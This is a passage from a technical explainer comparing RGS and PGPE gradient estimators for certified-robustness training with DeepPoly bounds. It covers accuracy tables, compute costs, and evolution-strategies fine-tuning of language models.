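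RGS is the backpropagated estimator applied to weights, so it misses jumps. In the single-unit example, its expected slope is Φ(w/s), without the jump term. This slope is positive everywhere, so descent lowers w past 0 and onto the higher plateau, just as ordinary gradient descent does.

With several weights, the averaged gradients may not be the gradient of any loss function. Balauca and colleagues give the example w₁ · sign(w₂), whose averaged gradient has a first component that depends on w₂ and a second component of zero. No function has such a gradient. In such cases, where training ends can depend on the path it takes.

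Even so, RGS did slightly better than PGPE on CNN3. This suggests that jumps were not the main obstacle for DeepPoly there, or that the variance of PGPE cancelled its advantage at jumps. Balauca and colleagues also compared the two methods on a smaller network and on CIFAR-10. The table adds the calculated error of PGPE for a locally linear loss:

| Dataset and pixel limit | Weights | PGPE error relative to gradient | PGPE | RGS |
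|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1,100 | 2.9 | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5,200 | 6.4 | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,800 | 7.3 | 39.0% | 41.1% |

PGPE wins only on the smallest network, where its gradient estimate is most accurate. Three settings on two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but the variance calculation predicts this order.

PGPE also allows training with bounds that have no usable gradient. On the smallest network, Balauca and colleagues used it with α-CROWN, which optimizes DeepPoly's lower lines for each batch. This raised certified accuracy from 85.00% to 85.15%, a gain too small to show that the tighter bound helped.

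### Cost and network size

In the main comparison, PGPE with DeepPoly made 150 passes through 60,000 images with 256 perturbed networks, or about 2.3 billion bound computations. At the reported speed, this takes 540 GPU-hours for a network with 5,200 weights. For CNN5, which has 166,000 weights on MNIST, Balauca and colleagues estimate 40 GPU-hours per pass, or 6,000 for 150 passes. Ordinary IBP training of CNN5 takes ten minutes on one GPU. The error in PGPE's gradient estimate would also be larger for CNN5, at about 36 times the length of the gradient.

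RGS takes about one GPU-hour per pass on CNN5, a fortieth of the time estimated for PGPE, and it scaled to networks with over a million weights. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 59.3% of images using a network with 1.25 million weights. MTL-IBP, a leading method that combines IBP with adversarial training, certified 56.4% with the same network. But MTL-IBP reached 63.2% with a network of 17 million weights, for which DeepPoly is too computationally demanding even without smoothing. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds during training.

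### The same estimator on language models

Researchers have used value-based weight gradients at a far larger scale to fine-tune language models, under the name evolution strategies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 noise draws per update. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for 7 billion weights, the error of such an update is about 15,000 times its component along the gradient. Yet Dailey and colleagues found that training made steady progress, even when all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the original. Most of the error seems to fall in directions that barely affect the task. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found weight changes that were about 90 times as large as those from a gradient-based method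 of similar accuracy and mostly resembled a random walk. After training on four tasks, the model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%. These models were already pretrained, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining itself needs many more draws. A large number of weights therefore does not rule out the estimator, but it is probably much harder to use when a certified-training loss is sensitive to small weight changes.
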